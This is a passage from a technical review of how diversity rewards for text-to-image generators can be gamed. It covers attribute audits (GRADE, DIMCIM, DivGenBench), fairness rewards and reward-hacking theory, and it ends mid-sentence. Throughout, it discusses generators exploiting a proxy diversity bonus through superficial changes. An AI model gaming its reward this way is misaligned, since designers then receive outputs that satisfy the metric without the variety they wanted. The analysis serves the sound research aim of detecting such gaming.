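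*T-DIG* also contains a rare case in which embedding distance and human judgment give opposite results. *T-DIG* trained the language model with a reward for variety along the requested axis. Raters then saw the user's request next to two sets of four images and scored each set from 1 to 10 on how much it varied in the requested way. One rival method was CADS, the noise-adding sampling technique, which has no information about the request.

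| Generator | DreamSim spread, CADS | DreamSim spread, T-DIG | Raters favoured T-DIG over CADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.540 | 0.443 | 80.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.520 | 0.473 | 60.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.560 | 0.470 | 64.3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.478 | 0.474 | 69.6% |

The spread is a Vendi Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which raters found T-DIG's set more varied in the requested way and at least as faithful to the prompt.

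CADS had a larger spread than T-DIG on all four generators, though only slightly on FLUX.2. But its average variety rating ranged from 3.9 to 5.1 across the generators, while T-DIG's ranged from 7.4 to 8.3. Images can therefore be far apart in an embedding and still have little of the variety that someone asked for.

A generator that gamed a diversity bonus would exploit this gap, but CADS is not an example of gaming, because it was not rewarded for distance in training. The comparison also favours T-DIG, because it had the user's request to work from. Nor does the comparison show that CADS varied only the surface, since users sometimes asked for a surface change.

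### What user studies have asked

The following user studies show whether the questions researchers usually ask could reveal when variety is only superficial. None of them compares a generator trained with a diversity bonus to the same generator trained without one.

Sorokin and colleagues asked 20 participants to compare rows of images from two versions of a reward-tuned generator, ReFL and ImageReFL. In ReFL, the tuned model performs every denoising step. In ImageReFL, the untuned base model performs most of the steps and a tuned model finishes the image. Participants could choose either row or express no preference, and cast 4,800 votes across three questions about diversity, match to the prompt and attractiveness.

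ImageReFL won the diversity question in all four setups, with win rates between 68.5 and 77.25 per cent. People were not simply choosing the row they liked more. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on HPSv2.1, ImageReFL's win rate was 74.0 per cent for diversity but only 45.9 per cent for attractiveness.

The study could not have shown whether variety was only on the surface, because raters were asked how far the images differed in "content, colors, composition, and other visual elements". A rater who noticed eight colour schemes would be right to call the row diverse. Sorokin and colleagues report that ReFL made faces more alike and put similar spots of light in the backgrounds. ImageReFL could have won votes by fixing either problem. It uses the base model for the early steps, which probably restores some structural variety but, judging by the RefMix samples, can also bring back variation in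 lighting and background.

Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, leave the generator unchanged and adjust the starting noise until a set of four images scores higher on a chosen diversity measure. The measures include colour-histogram distance, LPIPS, DreamSim, DINOv2 distance, the log-determinant and the Vendi Score. Participants compared these sets with sets optimised for DINOv2 distance and chose the more varied grid.

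Participants preferred the sets optimised for the log-determinant or the Vendi Score. Harrington and colleagues point out that an average distance can rise because one image differs greatly from the rest, while these two scores depend more on the whole set. The preference is useful evidence about which formula to choose, but it gives little evidence about which kind of variety people prefer, because the log-determinant sets varied in colour, pose and style together, and participants may have responded to any of these.

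The colour-histogram sets could serve as an artificial version of a gamed bonus, since the measure they maximise doesn't depend on shape or position. Having raters count the poses in those sets would show whether people can look past a change of colour, which the question about overall variety doesn't require them to do.

*Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) used slightly narrower wording. Its 32 participants compared 30 pairs on "Diversity & Creativity", defined as semantic distinctiveness and variation. They preferred the paper's noise-adjustment method to CADS 83.55 per cent of the time and to Particle Guidance, another sampling technique, 78.06 per cent of the time. The word "semantic" directs attention to meaning, but "creativity" might lead people to give credit for an unusual style.

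Overall image quality may also have influenced people's answers about diversity. Against CADS, the method won on quality and prompt match almost as often (78.71 per cent) as on diversity. Against Particle Guidance, it won on quality and prompt match only 58.71 per cent of the time, so quality is unlikely to explain the whole result.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the most usefully worded questions, which cover variety in identity, style, layout and tone separately. Its method, D²-Align, learns a correction for the reward model's bias towards certain looks, such as glossy images, and has no diversity bonus. Twenty evaluators chose the best of five models on 80 sets of images, 20 for each kind of variety, so an even split would give each model 20 per cent of the votes.

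D²-Align did best on all four, with 35.2 per cent of the choices for identity, 37.3 for style and 33.7 for tone. For tone, the untuned base model, FLUX, received 26.7 per cent, while two generators tuned with versions of GRPO received 10.3 and 7.7 per cent. Ordinary reward tuning therefore seems to reduce surface variety as well, and people notice the loss. A bonus that restored only variety in colour and lighting would still bring back something that tuning had removed.

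However, the prompts within a set differed. They asked for particular art styles or kinds of lighting, and evaluators chose the model that best delivered the requested variety without repetition. The study therefore measured whether a tuned generator can still follow varied instructions, not how much its pictures differ when the prompt stays the same. The four questions would suit a test for gaming if every image in a set came from one prompt. A generator that had gamed its bonus should then do well on tone or style, but no better on identity and layout than one trained without the bonus.

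## What does an attribute-by-attribute audit show that a distance score hides?

An attribute audit counts breeds, poses, viewpoints and backgrounds separately, so it shows which of them vary within a set of images. A distance score combines them into one number. If a diversity bonus had produced only new backgrounds, only the background count would rise. Researchers have audited untuned generators, generators tuned without a bonus, and generators rewarded for the attributes themselves, but apparently none trained on a distance bonus.

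### How software does the counting

Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, automated the audit with a language model and a visual question-answering model, which takes an image and a question and returns an answer. GPT-4o did both jobs. For each concept, such as a cookie, the method has four steps:

1. The language model writes prompts that mention the concept but leave its attributes open. Three are ordinary ("a cookie during Christmas festivities") and three are odd (a cookie in a volcano crater). The generator makes 100 images for each prompt.
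2. The language model proposes about four attributes, each as a question with a list of possible answers. For a bear, one question asks for the species, and the list runs from polar bear to panda.
3. The question-answering model answers every question for every image, and the language model matches each answer to the list. GRADE drops answers that match nothing.
4. A formula turns the shares of the answers into a score.

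The formula is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

score = H / log₂(number of values on the list)

p(v) is the share of images with value v, and H is the entropy in bits. H is 0 when every image has the same value, 1 when two values are equally common, 2 when four are, and 3 when eight are. Dividing H by its maximum gives a score from 0 to 1.

### An audit of the eight retrievers

Suppose an audit of the eight retriever pictures covers five attributes. Every picture has a different background, and four colour palettes appear twice each. Breed, pose and viewpoint are the same in every picture. The table compares this set with an invented one in which every attribute has two values and each value appears in four pictures.

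| Attribute | Retriever set | Set with two values of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Palette | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Breed | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Pose | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Viewpoint | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Average | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The averages are equal at 1 bit, which looks moderate. Only the separate rows show that the retriever set's variation is superficial. An audit that reports only its average therefore hides this, as a distance score does.

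Dividing by the maximum doesn't help. If the list has eight backgrounds and four palettes, the retrievers score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which averages 0.4. That average is ordinary, since the 12 generators that Rassin and colleagues tested averaged between 0.32 and 0.54 for images from a single prompt.

*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for demographic bias, uses a stricter average, the geometric mean. It multiplies the normalised entropies for gender, age and race and takes the cube root, so that a high score on one attribute can't make up for a low score on another. The equivalent for five attributes would put the retrievers close to zero, but it would also give a very low score to eight breeds in eight poses that all faced the camera, a set most designers would much prefer to the retrievers. Publishing the results for each attribute is safer because they show how the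 two sets differ.

### Twelve generators

Rassin and colleagues applied GRADE to 100 everyday concepts and 405 questions, using 60,000 images from each generator. The scores in the first column are computed separately for each prompt, which is closer to what a diversity bonus is meant to increase. The scores in the second column pool all six prompts for a concept.

| Generator | One prompt at a time | Six prompts pooled |
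|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

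Larger generators tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.70 with the number of parameters), although Rassin and colleagues caution that comparing 12 models with different data and designs can't establish a cause. The averages also hide that, for most generators, individual scores cluster near 0 and near 1, with few attributes moderately varied. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.99 for the location of a neon sign at a retro diner, but 0 for whether a palace rug had a pattern, because every rug had one. Depending on the generator, the same value appeared in at least four out of five images in 49 to 70 per cent of the single-prompt counts.

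GPT-4o's readings agreed fairly well with people's. On 1,000 images, it matched the majority answer of the three workers who labelled each image 90.2 per cent of the time. Agreement on the cake's shape in 1,800 pictures of cakes was 92.8 per cent. Of the 1,000 images, 115 fell under "none of the above". The generator had left out the concept in 92 of these, and the right answer was missing from the list in only three.

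Rassin and colleagues also checked whether older metrics capture the same information. They replaced entropy with total variation distance, which measures how far a generator's attribute shares are from those in its training images. Across 50 pairs of concept and attribute, its correlation was between 0 and 0.12 with FID and between −0.15 and −0.20 with recall, when both metrics used CLIP features. The negative correlation with recall is weak agreement, because a small total variation distance and a high recall both mean that the generator resembles its training data. Rassin and colleagues interpret it as a conflict. Either way, one can learn very little about any single attribute from FID or recall. Nobody has repeated the comparison with DreamSim or DINOv3 distance between siblings, which the bonuses reward.

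### Does it, and can it?

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a generator produces an attribute unprompted from whether it can produce it on request, which GRADE does not. The benchmark covers 30 everyday objects and 494 attributes, with 930 general prompts and 14,641 that name an attribute. For a dog, for example, the kinds of attribute are colour, breed and position.

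DIMCIM doesn't assign each image a single label. A question-answering model gives the probability that the image shows, say, a metal dining table, and the score for "metal" is

S(metal) = average probability of metal − average probability of the other materials

With general prompts, a score S far from zero means the generator favours or neglects metal. The summary, the Does-It Metric, is 1 minus the average absolute value of S. The Can-It Metric is the average of S when the prompt names the attribute.

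| Generator | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (Meta, unreleased) | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The larger generators were less balanced by default but better at following a request. All of them drew mostly passenger planes when asked for an airplane, and some could draw a military one when the prompt named it.

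The Does-It summary understates collapse in an attribute with many values. Suppose a generator makes only one of eight breeds, and the model recognises it perfectly. S is then 1 for that breed and −1/7 for each of the other seven, so the average absolute value is 0.25 and the Does-It score is 0.75, which is fairly high for a complete collapse of breed. The scores for individual attributes, which Teotia and colleagues also examine, don't have this problem.

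The Can-It question would be useful after reward tuning. If a collapsed generator still draws a greyhound when prompted for one, it can produce the breed but no longer does so by default. The user could then recover some variety by changing the prompt. Low scores both by default and when prompted would mean a more serious loss.

### DivGenBench and reward-tuned generators

The paper that introduced D²-Align also contains a benchmark, DivGenBench, built to measure collapse after reward tuning. Chen, Hu and colleagues wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety, and gave each kind its own measure:

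- **Identity:** the average similarity between generated faces, according to a face-recognition network. Lower means more varied.
- **Style:** the range of real paintings that the generated ones resemble. The measure finds each image's nearest neighbour in the WikiArt collection, estimates how many different paintings would turn up with unlimited images, and divides by the same estimate for real art.
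- **Layout:** 1 minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images.
- **Tone:** the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast, added together.

They tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPS-v2.1 as the task reward. None of the methods has a diversity bonus.

| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | Identity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
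| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Under Flow-GRPO the style score fell by three-quarters, tone by 59 per cent and layout by 31 per cent, and faces became more alike. Because the scales differ, these percentages can't be compared to tell which kind of variety fell most, but variety clearly fell in both surface and structure.

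The four measures don't always move together. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a CLIP score to the reward, DanceGRPO's faces became slightly more varied than the untuned model's (0.252 against 0.280), while its style score dropped further, to 0.108. A single diversity score could easily have shown no change.

D²-Align did best on all four measures, but it reached a lower task reward than Flow-GRPO, and a lower reward by itself tends to preserve variety. Two runs with the same HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343 allow a fairer comparison: Flow-GRPO trained with the added CLIP score, and D²-Align trained without it. D²-Align was still more varied on every measure, with 0.253 against 0.133 for style and 0.636 against 0.506 for layout. The two runs were trained on different rewards, so the match is only partial.

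Three of the four measures, like the user study built on the same prompts, test whether a generator still follows varied requests, not how much its images vary for a single prompt. Only the fourth, layout, compares images made from the same prompt, such as "A studio shot of three boats on a clean white background." It depends only on where a detector finds the objects, so a new colour or backdrop should leave it almost unchanged. That makes it a promising check on a generator trained with a diversity bonus. But it can also be gamed, because moving the same object to the left or making it smaller would raise the score.

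### How to audit a training run

To find out whether a generator has gamed its bonus, a researcher would train it twice, once with the bonus and once without, and audit both versions. The researcher should fix the list of attributes before training, so that nobody can pick attributes to make the result look better. The audit should use the same prompts and the same number of images for both versions, and should compare them at the same task reward, as Passaro and colleagues did with their distance scores.

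Subtracting one profile from the other shows where the gain came from. In this invented example, the version with the bonus makes the retriever set:

| Attribute | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 bit | 3 bits | +2 bits |
| Palette | 0 bits | 2 bits | +2 bits |
| Breed | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Pose | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Viewpoint | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

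The average rises from 0.2 bits to 1 bit, and any of the embedding distances would probably rise too. But the whole gain is in background and palette, so if the designer wanted variety in breed, pose and viewpoint, the generator has gamed the bonus. Real results would rarely be so clear-cut. If breed had also gained half a bit, the bonus would have partly worked, and the table would show to what extent.

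Eight images per prompt would be too few. They would usually miss a rare breed, and their entropy can't exceed 3 bits, so their GRADE score could never exceed 0.75 on a list of 16 values. GRADE uses 100 images per prompt, which is more sensible. To test whether two generators really differed, Rassin and colleagues shuffled the generators' scores 100,000 times and counted how often chance produced as large a gap. The same test would work for each attribute separately, with several training runs per version to account for random variation between runs.

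The audit should also report how many images it dropped. GRADE discards images in which the concept is missing, so the profile would not show if a bonus made the generator omit the dog more often. This is a realistic worry because, across the 12 generators, those with more "none of the above" answers also had higher diversity scores, with a correlation of 0.80.

### What can go wrong

**An audit counts labelling errors as variety.** If all 100 pictures show a golden retriever and the labelling model labels ten of them as Labradors, the audit reports 0.47 bits of breed variety that doesn't exist. Rassin and colleagues found an error rate of about 10 per cent. Comparing two versions of a generator would cancel the errors if they were equally common in both, but they may not be. On the cake pictures, GPT-4o's labels matched people's 99.5 per cent of the time for SDXL-Turbo and 88 per cent for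 Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Errors that depend on the background would be worse, because a gamed bonus changes the background. Teotia and colleagues found that when their question repeated the full prompt, such as "a metal dining table in a living room", the living room affected the score for metal. They shortened the question to the object and its attribute, which reduces this effect but may not remove it. A retriever in evening light could still be mistaken for a darker breed. People should therefore check a sample of images from both versions of the generator, and look most carefully at any breed or pose that appears only with the bonus.

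**Values can overlap.** GRADE's list of materials for a bin includes metal, steel, stainless steel and aluminium. A viewer could hardly tell these apart, like the look-alike chairs in Albuquerque and colleagues' human study. If the model spreads identical bins over these four labels, the entropy rises by up to 2 bits.

An audit can miss changes in attributes that aren't on its list. One that covers breed, pose and viewpoint would miss a bonus that made the dogs older or younger. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a method that could find some of these changes by comparing versions of a generator with and without the bonus. A vision-language model takes a grid of images from two generators and names attributes that are more common in one. CLIP then scores every image for each attribute, and the method averages the differences over many prompts.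 It detects attributes that have become more common, not necessarily more varied, and relies on CLIP to confirm them. But if it found "beach", "snow" and "brick wall" and no breeds or poses, that would strongly suggest that the added variation was superficial.

**Attributes can move together.** In the set with two values of everything, the eight pictures might show many combinations of breed, pose and background, or they might be four copies of one greyhound picture and four of one retriever picture. Each row of the audit would show 1 bit in both cases. Counting combinations instead gives the copies 1 bit in total and eight different combinations 3 bits. In the retriever set, if snow always comes with a cold palette and sunset with a warm one, the background and palette rows partly count the same change twice, so the rows add up to 5 bits when the pictures differ by only 3. However, the number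 of possible combinations grows quickly, so counting them requires many more images.

**Equal shares may be the wrong target.** Entropy is highest when every value is equally common, but few people want as many blue bananas as yellow ones. Rassin and colleagues found that when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was given captions from its training data that didn't specify an attribute, its images were about as varied as the originals (0.62 against 0.64). A low score can therefore reflect how common each value is in the world, or at least on the web, rather than a fault in the generator. The choice of target matters more for deciding how much variety is enough than for detecting gaming, which compares two versions of one generator.

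### Rewarding the attributes directly

If an audit can measure the variety a designer wants, the designer could also use it as the diversity bonus. A bonus for variety in breed doesn't reward a new backdrop unless the backdrop changes how the audit classifies the breed. Several methods now use such bonuses, mostly for people's appearance.

The simplest attribute-based reward covers one attribute. DisCo, as described in Liu, He and Li's survey of reward tuning, compares the faces within a picture of several people and penalises similar ones. The share of unique faces rose from below 50 per cent to 98.6 per cent. DisCo rewards variety within one picture, so it doesn't address near-identical pictures for the same prompt.

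Fair-GRPO, the training method in *HoloFair*, counts labels within the group. If N_k of the N images have label k, each of them gets

reward = log((N − N_k) / N_k)

apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero. With seven retrievers and one greyhound, and only those two labels, each retriever would get −1.95 and the greyhound +1.95. Fair-GRPO does this for gender, age and race, centres the rewards for attributes with more than two labels, and adds the results. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the benchmark's overall fairness score rose from 0.521 to 0.677, with little change in image quality.

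Chen, Zhou and colleagues used the same classifiers to compute the reward and the fairness score, but on different prompts. They conclude that the generator did not hack the reward, because the fairness score rose along with it during training. However, the classifiers got gender, age and race all correct for 89.7 per cent of test images, so the generator could produce faces that they mislabel, which would raise both scores. The rise in the fairness score shows that the gain carried over to new prompts, but it doesn't show whether another observer would see it.

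Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, did use independent auditors. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores every image on every value, takes the best score in a set of k images for each value, and adds these up. Suppose there are three breeds and every retriever scores 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A set of identical retrievers totals 1.00. Replacing one with a clear greyhound raises the total to 1.85, while another retriever adds nothing. If each image has exactly one label, and label d has probability q_d, the expected total is

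Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

For any k above 1, this is highest when all the labels are equally likely.

In the main experiment, the values were five categories of perceived race, as judged by CLIP. Onoda and colleagues then tested the tuned generator on 200 occupation prompts with two other evaluators not used in training: Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and FairFace, a face classifier. The score is 1 if the categories are equally common and 0 if only one appears.

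| Evaluator | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Counting reward | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 0.423 | 0.479 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.286 | 0.385 | 0.644 |
| FairFace | 0.494 | 0.561 | 0.771 |

MultiMaxPO's gains were larger on the two independent evaluators than on CLIP, whereas gaming CLIP would produce the opposite pattern. The counting reward, which copies Fair-GRPO's design, produced smaller gains that also carried over to the independent evaluators. This gives Fair-GRPO's formula some of the independent support that *HoloFair* lacks.

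Onoda and colleagues varied k and scored the results with CLIP, which had supplied the reward, and two independent evaluators. All three scores rose up to k = 5. From 5 to 13, CLIP's score kept rising while the other two levelled off, so relying on CLIP alone would have made a larger k look better. They ran each setting once and have not yet checked any of the results with human raters. CLIP's labels are also unreliable. It classed 212 of 500 White faces in a test set as Latino.

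The table pools images from all the prompts, which can hide collapse within each one. If a generator drew every engineer as one race and every nurse as another, the pooled shares could still be even. The improvement was much smaller on single prompts. All five categories appeared in 19 per cent of MultiMaxPO's 16-image batches, compared with 9 per cent for the base model and 86 per cent for a perfectly even generator.

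In another experiment, Onoda and colleagues deliberately rewarded variety in colour, a surface attribute, and the generator produced it. They scored images on seven colour categories using a fixed rule applied to the pixels, then multiplied the scores by PickScore to discourage ugly pictures. The average best score per colour in a batch of 12 rose from 0.236 to 0.370. Tuning on the same colour scores one image at a time left it at 0.227.

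The same should hold for breeds, but a collapsed generator poses a problem because MultiMaxPO can only rebalance the kinds of picture that the generator still makes. Its scores are matters of degree, so it gives credit for a category even when no image clearly belongs to it. In a group of eight retrievers, the "greyhound" credit would go to whichever retriever the classifier scored as most like a greyhound, perhaps because the dog looked thinner or had a racetrack behind it. Training could then gradually produce real greyhounds, or it could produce more racetracks, and only an auditor that doesn't share the classifier's mistakes could tell which had happened. This is an inference from the formula.

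## Can any embedding metric rule the gaming out?

No fixed embedding can rule out this gaming for every purpose. A metric that exactly ignores a stated list of surface changes removes the bonus for them, but someone has to write the list, and a generator can still earn the bonus through changes that aren't on it. The argument for this is mostly algebraic. The experiments below used similarity metrics, untuned generators or simulated agents, not an image generator trained on a diversity bonus.

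### The argument in steps

Two pictures might show the same retriever in the same pose, one on a lawn and the other on a beach. An embedding gives them either the same list of numbers or different lists.

If two pictures have different embeddings, the distance between them is positive. In a group of pictures of retrievers on lawns, replacing one lawn with a beach then raises the average distance, which increases a bonus that grows with distance.

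If an embedding gives the same vector to pictures that differ only in their background, the bonus won't reward adding a beach, even when the designer wants one. Someone collecting pictures to train a dog detector needs many settings, but this embedding would treat the same dog against eight backdrops as eight copies of one picture. So one embedding can't serve both that person and the designer of a children's book who considers a new backdrop superficial.

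The same conflict can arise between prompts. A generator could return these two pictures for both "a dog" and "a golden retriever outdoors", but the second prompt already fixes the breed, so the setting is one of the main things left to vary.

Apples are a less conclusive example than the retriever. An embedding that ignored colour everywhere would remove the reward for recolouring a dog's coat, but it would also treat a red apple and a green apple as identical. In principle, a network could avoid this by detecting whether the picture shows a dog or an apple, and ignoring colour only for the dog. Detecting the subject doesn't help in the retriever example, because both designers are comparing the same two images.

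An embedding that responds strongly to pose and only weakly to backdrops helps when a group contains both kinds of difference. It doesn't help in a collapsed group, where only the backdrops differ, if the bonus is normalised like DRIFT's, because the normalisation discards the absolute size of the differences. The incentive disappears only if the embedding doesn't respond to backdrops at all, because all eight pictures then tie.

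### Exact invariance to a stated list

Suppose the designer lists the changes that should earn nothing. An embedding f is invariant to the list if

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every picture x and every listed change g

If an embedding ignores a given list of superficial changes, those changes don't alter any distance between images in the group, so the generator can't increase its diversity bonus by making them, however long training runs.

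If the metric converts each picture to greyscale before encoding it, changing the hue without changing any pixel's brightness doesn't affect the distance between pictures, whichever encoder is used. The generator can still earn the bonus by making the dog lighter or darker, or by giving it a different texture.

The designer also has to check what the listed changes can add up to. If pictures A and B have the same embedding, and so do B and C, then so do A and C. If the list included "a slight change in the shape of the muzzle", enough of these changes would give a retriever and a greyhound the same embedding. Hue is safer because repeated hue changes still only change the hue. But coat colour helps distinguish some breeds, and a metric that ignores it loses that information.

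### Why someone has to choose the features

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, proved in 1969, shows that counting shared properties can't measure similarity unless some properties are given more weight in advance. There are 2^n possible classes of n distinct objects. Two objects agree on a class if both belong to it or neither does. Any two objects agree on exactly half of the classes, so by this count every pair is equally similar.

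Three pictures (a retriever on a lawn, the same retriever on a beach and a greyhound on a lawn) can form eight classes, counting the empty one. Four of these contain both retriever pictures or neither: the empty class, the class of all three, the class of just the two retriever pictures, and the class of just the greyhound picture. Four classes also contain both lawn pictures or neither.

The theorem requires every class to count equally, including arbitrary ones such as "the beach retriever and the greyhound". If "same breed" counts for more than "same setting", the two retrievers become the closest pair. Image encoders do weight some differences more than others, because of their design and training. The theorem shows only that such a preference has to come from something other than counting shared classes. It doesn't prove that an embedding can't weight breed more heavily than background,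 and it has no bearing on what a generator will learn.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in 1972, arguing that similarity depends on which properties are important, and that this changes with context and interest. His argument is about the concept of similarity, not neural networks. One reply is that people's overall sense of similarity is far from arbitrary, because it evolved to be useful, for instance in recognising a tiger. This partly supports DreamSim, whose developers trained it on instinctive human judgments, but those judgments may not be right for choosing a portrait of a dog.

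The choice of similarity function can change what a system learns, as Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, showed with simulated agents in a two-dimensional square. Each agent learned eight ways of moving, which the paper calls skills, and its only reward was the Vendi Score of the resulting paths. Lintunen trained agents with three different similarity functions:

- When similarity was the cosine between the paths' average positions, the paths fanned out at different angles around the origin.
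- When it depended on the distance between those averages, the paths pushed away from one another.
- When it compared the area that each path covered, the agent learned some tight paths and some wide ones.

Another agent learned 16 skills under a mixture of the first and last similarity functions, and its paths varied in both angle and spread. The diversity formula was the same throughout, so the similarity function determined which kind of variety earned a reward.

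These are paths on a plane, and nobody tested whether the skills were useful for later tasks. Lintunen also notes that many similarity functions have several quite different optima, so choosing a function doesn't fully determine the outcome. The paper warns that a related family of methods can produce "trivially diverse skills" with badly chosen features, which is similar to generating eight images of the same retriever with different backdrops.

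### When is a proxy reward safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a pair of rewards, such as a proxy and the true objective, is hackable. A pair is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. A policy is the rule an agent follows, here the tuned generator. The proxy would be the distance bonus, and the true reward would be the variety the designer wants.

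Their main theorem is that if the set of policies contains an open set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. An open set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the result, because that smaller set also contains an open set.

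Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. For any reward, there is another that isn't constant, ranks the policies differently, and is still unhackable with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line.

Neither theorem applies directly to a diversity bonus. Both assume finitely many states and actions, but in denoising these are continuous. Both also assume that each state and action earns its own reward, but a picture's diversity depends on the other pictures in its group. The average distance between two pictures therefore depends on products of the generator's probabilities, while the original proof requires it to be linear in them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reproves the main theorem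 without linearity, so an extension to group rewards seems plausible, but the paper doesn't give one. Tuning a neural network also can't produce every small change in its policy, so the set of generators it can reach may not contain an open set.

The dog prompt leads to a similar conclusion without the theorem. Suppose the designer wants different breeds and measures this by the chance that two random pictures show different breeds. In the embedding, pictures with different backdrops are 0.15 apart and pictures with different breeds are 0.30 apart (both numbers are invented).

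Generator A always shows the same retriever and never repeats a backdrop, and its average distance is 0.15. Generator B always uses the same lawn and shows a greyhound in one picture out of ten. Two of its pictures show different breeds with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so its average distance is 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054. A therefore earns the larger bonus, even though the designer prefers B because its breeds vary.

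Moving breeds further apart in the embedding doesn't solve the problem. If B made only one greyhound in a hundred, breeds would have to be more than 7.5 apart for B to score higher than A, but cosine distance can't exceed 2. For any breed distance, B still scores lower than A if its share of greyhounds is small enough. The conflict between these two generators disappears only if the backdrop distance is zero.

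Whether the bonus conflicts with the designer's preferences also depends on which generators are available. If B could make only no greyhounds or half greyhounds, and breeds were 0.35 apart, the half-greyhound version would average 0.175 and beat A. With only these three generators, the bonus would never conflict with the designer's preferences. But conflicts are so hard to avoid because tuning can change the share of greyhounds by very small amounts.

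A conflicting pair of generators doesn't mean training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and call their own definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable standard "clearly too restrictive".

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes a looser standard for simulated environments that counts a conflict only if both sides disagree by more than a set tolerance. By that standard, an embedding that responds only weakly to backdrops would help in the case of the two generators. If the embedding placed backdrops 0.01 apart, the average distance could never be more than 0.01 higher for A than for B. But dividing by the group's standard deviation could still magnify that gap during training.

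### Axioms for diversity take the distances as given

If the choice of embedding can't solve the problem, a better formula might seem worth trying. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three requirements for any score that turns the distances among a fixed number of objects into a measure of diversity:

- **Monotonicity:** increasing any distance, without reducing another, must raise the score.
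- **Uniqueness:** a set must score higher with a new object than with a duplicate in its place.
- **Continuity:** the score must not jump when distances change slightly.

They checked 14 existing measures, and none satisfied all three. The table gives their results for the measures closest to the bonuses and metrics discussed here.

| Measure | Closest use | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
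|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | DRIFT, with squared distances | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum of nearest-neighbour distances | GARDO | No | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score | Evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | Determinantal rewards | No | No | Yes |

The failures can matter in practice. For 16 points in a unit square, the average distance between points is highest, at 0.91, when four points are placed at exactly the same spot in each corner. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare this with a more even arrangement, whose average is 0.71. A generator that maximised average distance could likewise produce copies of a few extreme pictures.

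The average distance can also fall when a new composition is introduced. If two copies of one picture sit at 0 on a line and two copies of another sit at 0.5, moving one picture from 0.5 to 0.25 creates a third composition but lowers the average distance from 0.33 to 0.29. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and finds that the Vendi Score falls too. It reports that the same problem also occurs near real DINOv2 embeddings.

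Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three objects in which making two of them more alike raises the determinant score. Adding the identity matrix, as Kazimi and colleagues do, doesn't always prevent this. Raising one pair's similarity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases det(L + I) from 6.36 to 6.39 if the other two similarities are 0.6 and 0.7.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard, so no known method computes them efficiently for large sets. They can still be computed for the small groups used in training. One of them requires finding the best subset of each size, and a group of eight has only 247 subsets with at least two members. A group of 24 has nearly 17 million, which is a lot to check at every update.

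Ban and colleagues found a measure that satisfies the axioms whenever the distances come from points in ordinary Euclidean space, and that a randomised algorithm can approximate quickly. Each picture contributes a mound of volume 1, centred on its embedding, and the score is the total volume that the mounds cover, counting overlaps once. For two pictures at distance r, this is

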